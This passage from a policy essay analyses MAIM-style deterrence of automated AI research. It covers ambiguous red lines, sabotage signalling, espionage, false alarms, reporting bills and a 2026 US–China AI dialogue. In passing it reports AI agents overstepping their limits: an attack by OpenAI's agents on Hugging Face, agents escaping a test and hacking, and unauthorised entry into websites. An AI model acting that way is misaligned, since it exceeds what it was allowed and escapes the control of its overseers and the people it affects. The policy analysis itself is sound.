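Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for MAIM rather than a precise rule, and it is a better argument than the one Hendrycks and Khoja give. A precise speed limit is worth the effort of setting because millions of people drive every day. But states may attempt an intelligence recursion only a handful of times, and nobody yet knows which features will make one dangerous.

A bill before the US Congress would require AI developers to report when a model can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research in some cases, without putting a number on "materially". Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in 2026, and PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists it as H.R. 9477. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce if it knew, or reasonably believed, that certain events had occurred.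 One such event is evidence that a model has this capability, where the developer knows or reasonably believes that it could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

Its wording is imperfect because it covers only an ability that a model shows "when unprompted". Claude sped up Anthropic's training code because the company asked it to, so a company could argue that such a result did not count. But the vagueness is tolerable, because the developer judges facts about its own model and can correct a report later. Failing to report could cost a company up to $2 million a day, while an unnecessary report would do it little harm, since the government could not use the contents to regulate it. The Secretary would also have 180 days to issue guidelines that avoid unnecessary ambiguity.

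A threat of sabotage lacks most of these advantages. A state would judge its rival's laboratories from outside, and a mistake could start a war. No court could settle disputes or clarify the limit with each ruling. If states attempt only a few recursions, they will have few cases to learn from, and they will learn only through attacks. The rarity that made a standard easier to adopt would also keep it vague.

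### Leaving something to chance

Schelling gave a stronger reason to think that uncertainty can deter. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". Nobody believes a state that promises to start a ruinous war over a small provocation. But a state can credibly take a step that makes war slightly more likely, because neither side fully controls what follows. If a war would cost the state 10,000 units, it would not start one deliberately to prevent 1,000 units of harm. It might accept a 5% risk of one, which has an expected cost of 500. If the confrontation carried the same risk every month, the chance of war within a year would be

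1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%,

so both sides would have a strong reason to end it.

Uncertainty also makes salami tactics riskier. Suppose a rival can go from 50% to 100% automation in 25 steps of two points each. It gains 12 units from each step, and sabotage would cost it 100. If the state credibly announces the step that will bring sabotage, the rival takes every earlier step for free. Now suppose the rival knows only that sabotage will come at one of the 25 steps, and that each is equally likely. After k safe steps, the chance that the next one brings sabotage is

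1 / (25 − k).

The rival's first step has a 4% chance of provoking sabotage. The expected loss is 4 units, less than the gain, so the rival takes the step. After 17 steps without sabotage, the next step has a 12.5% chance of provoking it. The expected loss of 12.5 units now exceeds the gain, so the rival stops at 84% automation.

But the rival gets that far only if sabotage was due at one of the last eight steps. In the other 17 of the 25 cases (68%), the state has already attacked. With a clear and credible line, the rival would have stopped just short of it, and the state would not have had to attack. In this example, ambiguity removes the free steps by making the state carry out its threat more often.

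A harsher threat would reduce the number of attacks. If the response would cause the rival a loss of 400, even the first step would have an expected loss of 16, and the rival would stay at 50%. The American threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons may work this way. It does no harm if that threat also prevents minor attacks, because no useful industry depends on attacking a rival's power grid. But the early steps in AI research include ordinary work that states would leave alone under MAIM, and a threat harsh enough to make ambiguity effective would deter that work too.

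Real governments may be more or less cautious than the example assumes. Abecassis notes that risk-averse leaders might avoid a gamble that looked worthwhile on average, which would help MAIM. But uncertainty could also lead them to assume the worst about a rival and gamble to avoid defeat. He adds that because private companies do most of the AI work, a government may hesitate to restrain them for fear of losing its chance to win.

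### Why a rival needs to know what is safe

Schelling also wrote that a threat to shoot if someone takes one more step works only with an implied promise not to shoot if they stop. Ambiguity damages MAIM most by weakening this promise.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their reason, which is that a state that halts its AI development loses its program, just as a victim of sabotage does. Suppose that a rival without an advanced program is in a position worth 40, whether it gave the program up or lost it. If superintelligence would be worth 1,000 and the rival has a 5% chance of getting past the saboteurs, defiance is worth

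0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 40 = 88.

Defiance is then more than twice as good as halting.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, which is that MAIM ties its threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and pushes rivals towards safer ones, so a rival that complies keeps most of its program. If that program is worth 100, complying is better than defying. But this assumes that the rival knows which methods are safe. If the line is so vague that a rival that complies is still sabotaged with probability q, complying is worth only 100 − 60q, and defying is better again once q exceeds 20%. A state can therefore be vague about how it would respond to a recursion, but it has to be fairly clear about what it will not attack.

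### Sabotage as a message

When talks have not clarified the limit, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the early rungs of the escalation ladder to clarify it. Mild sabotage would signal the attacker's growing discomfort and willingness to go further. Even a rival determined to continue would have to spend money on protecting its laboratories. If it ignored demands for transparency and negotiation, other states could conclude that it had hostile intentions.

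The ladder makes ambiguity safer, because a mistake on a low rung does less harm than one on a high rung. If hackers wrongly disrupt a data center for a week, its owner can recover, whereas a missile strike could kill people and bring retaliation. But mild sabotage is easy to misread. The ladder starts with covert attacks, and a laboratory whose training runs keep failing may look for a bug, as Anthropic did when its jobs crashed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone tracing sabotage to its source. That may be right for slowing a rival down, but it cannot be right for sending a message, because a company that suspects an accident will not change its plans to satisfy a foreign government.

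Even an obvious attack does little to show where the limit is. A leading laboratory might be training a large model, running 30,000 agents, and selling cyber tools to its government. If an attack damaged its data center, the laboratory would know that a rival objected to something, but might not know which activity. The attacker would have to explain its objection, which it could have done before the attack.

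Protective measures are also poor evidence of hostile intentions. Fist and colleagues want American companies to protect their models to the highest security levels because theft is a real danger. A laboratory with no plan for a recursion has nearly as much reason to take these precautions as one about to start, so rivals should infer little from them.

### The circle around transparency

Abecassis's objection that MAIM is circular still applies if the line is ambiguous, because a state would need inspections to make the threats that are meant to win them. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage instead, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how delicate this would be. A regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if states can see much of each other's AI projects and can disrupt them. Laboratory security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous models from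 terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign governments to get in. The paper's 2025 assessment was that visibility and the potential for sabotage were both probably high, because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

Governments have strong reasons to learn more about rivals' AI research and to conceal their own. Fist and colleagues recommend that American intelligence agencies collect more on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and research leaders, while helping American companies detect and mislead foreign spies. If China did the same, each side would be trying to undermine the other's intelligence gathering. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), adds that a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too. A state that discovers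 a foreign agent in its laboratory therefore has no reason to assume that the agent was only monitoring progress for deterrence.

A state could also treat a refusal of inspections as the trigger for an attack. Both sides can see a refusal, so the line would be clear, and the state would not need to know what was happening inside the laboratory. But laboratories have commercial reasons to refuse inspectors, so the state might attack a company that had done nothing dangerous. Abecassis says that similar attempts to gain access by attacking harmless targets seem unprecedented, and warns that states would have to examine any transparency gained this way with the utmost care.

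Inspectors would still need something to measure. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions, but find no comparable physical test that would reveal a harmful AI system before it caused harm.

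### False alarms

Arnold worries more broadly that states will misread what they see. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, the United States might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and sabotage it. If China instead invented a much better model architecture, American intelligence might miss it. Arnold recalls that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers achieved so much with so little computing power.

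Bayes' rule shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is attempting a recursion, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of real attempts and in 10% of harmless cases. When the sign appears, the chance that the attempt is real is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A state that attacked whenever it saw the sign would be wrong about seven times in ten. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress.

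If the state waited for two independent signs of the same quality, the chance that the attempt was real would rise to 77%, but the state would miss 36% of real attempts instead of 20%. Arnold wants governments to track algorithms, architectures and efficient uses of data as well as chips, computing power, data centers, talent and energy. This is sensible, but the signs are often not independent. A harmless nationwide cloud service would need chips, data centers and electricity, so it would produce all three signs at once.

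He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. This danger is real if a state believes its rival is about to win. But fear of being sabotaged is a weaker motive for striking first than fear of being overtaken, because sabotaging a rival's data centers would not protect the attacker's own. The rival would still have its hackers and missiles, and it would have a new reason to use them.

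Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hidden progress and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is largely true, and a state that feared for its survival might attack without any doctrine. But a doctrine that encourages governments to prepare sabotage and treat it as legitimate will probably make some of them more willing to act on weak evidence. Escalation ladders and talks would offset this only if governments used them patiently, which is hardest when they think time is short.

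### Earlier and broader triggers

States could also try to deter something easier to observe than automated research. Abecassis prefers deterring advanced chip making or the concentration of computing power. Chip making is the clearer target because it depends on large factories and a few kinds of specialised machine. Fist and colleagues think the most significant chokepoint is the machines that print circuits using deep ultraviolet light. American export controls already restrict these machines without any threat of sabotage. Fist and colleagues estimate that the controls have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power.

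The United States can use only about ten times as much computing power as China, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent chips. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which Fist and colleagues call the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A red line around Chinese factories or data centers would have missed that training run. To cover such training, a state might have to threaten data centers in third countries, which would give many more governments a stake in the dispute.

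Detecting computing power also does not show what it is used for. Power meters might distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but an automated AI researcher is itself a finished model being run, like a customer service chatbot. Meters might therefore detect the experiments that automated researchers launch but miss the researchers themselves.

A limit on concentrated computing would greatly hinder useful AI. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that data centers could use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. Not all of that is for AI, but the limit would affect hospitals, banks and software companies as well as laboratories. The table compares these lines with the other options.

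| Option | Clarity to both sides | Timing | Cost to useful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy, as in MAIM | Low, because observers must judge what the remaining people do | Late | Low |
| Deliberately ambiguous line | Low until talks or sabotage clarify it | Uncertain | Uncertain, since cautious companies may give up harmless work |
| Chip making | High | Very early | Very high |
| Concentrated computing power | Fairly high for its location, low for its use | Early | High |
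| Several indicators together | Moderate, if both sides agree how to combine them | Early or late, depending on the rule | Low, if false alarms are rare |
| Duty to report | Moderate, because developers judge their own models | Early, if they report honestly | Very low |

No option does well on every criterion. An early red line on computing power is easier to monitor because it does not try to separate dangerous AI from the rest, but for the same reason it would restrict much useful AI. Some of MAIM's defenders prefer a trigger based on the gap between rivals, which would restrict little useful AI but would be hard to measure.

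Reporting duties are the least burdensome option, and the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues were more willing to support transparency than fixed red lines. Existing law requires little such reporting. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Besides the House bill, they describe the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Department of Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. These bills would still let companies decide whether to publish how far they had automated their research.

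A reporting duty cannot deter another state by itself. The House bill would exempt reports from public disclosure, and a rival could not rely on them even if they were public. The duty could still reduce the chance of a mistaken attack if it gave the government accurate information to pass on in a crisis.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China began building a way to share such facts in September 2026. After Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

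The American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different names for the subject. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The difference is mostly harmless in a press release, but it would matter in a threat, because MAIM is about superintelligence in the strict sense, while a warning against "dangerous SI" in Trump's usage could apply to a chatbot.

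InfoCom noted that neither the US nor China specified which incidents would justify using their planned AI incident channel or what information they would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each country first needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

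Those incidents are much easier to recognise than a recursion. Reporting them would also help prevent false alarms, since Washington could warn Beijing that an American company's agents had escaped from a test before anyone mistook their hacking for an attack. But a laboratory that automated its research smoothly would have no incident to report, even though MAIM is meant to deter that development.

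Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". They were also setting up the direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi for the third time that year, and that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

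These aims are closer to what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Such measures suit a period when governments are still deciding what they think of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja want the talks to go further, with states explaining how they would respond to specific developments. Fist and colleagues suggest that the two governments start by discussing which verification tools they would accept and whether a third party should do the checking. American and Chinese companies already signed common safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A shared test of whether human judgment is "in command" of AI research would give both governments part of the common understanding that an ambiguous threat requires. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, doubts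 that they will go much further. He thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, partly because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up.
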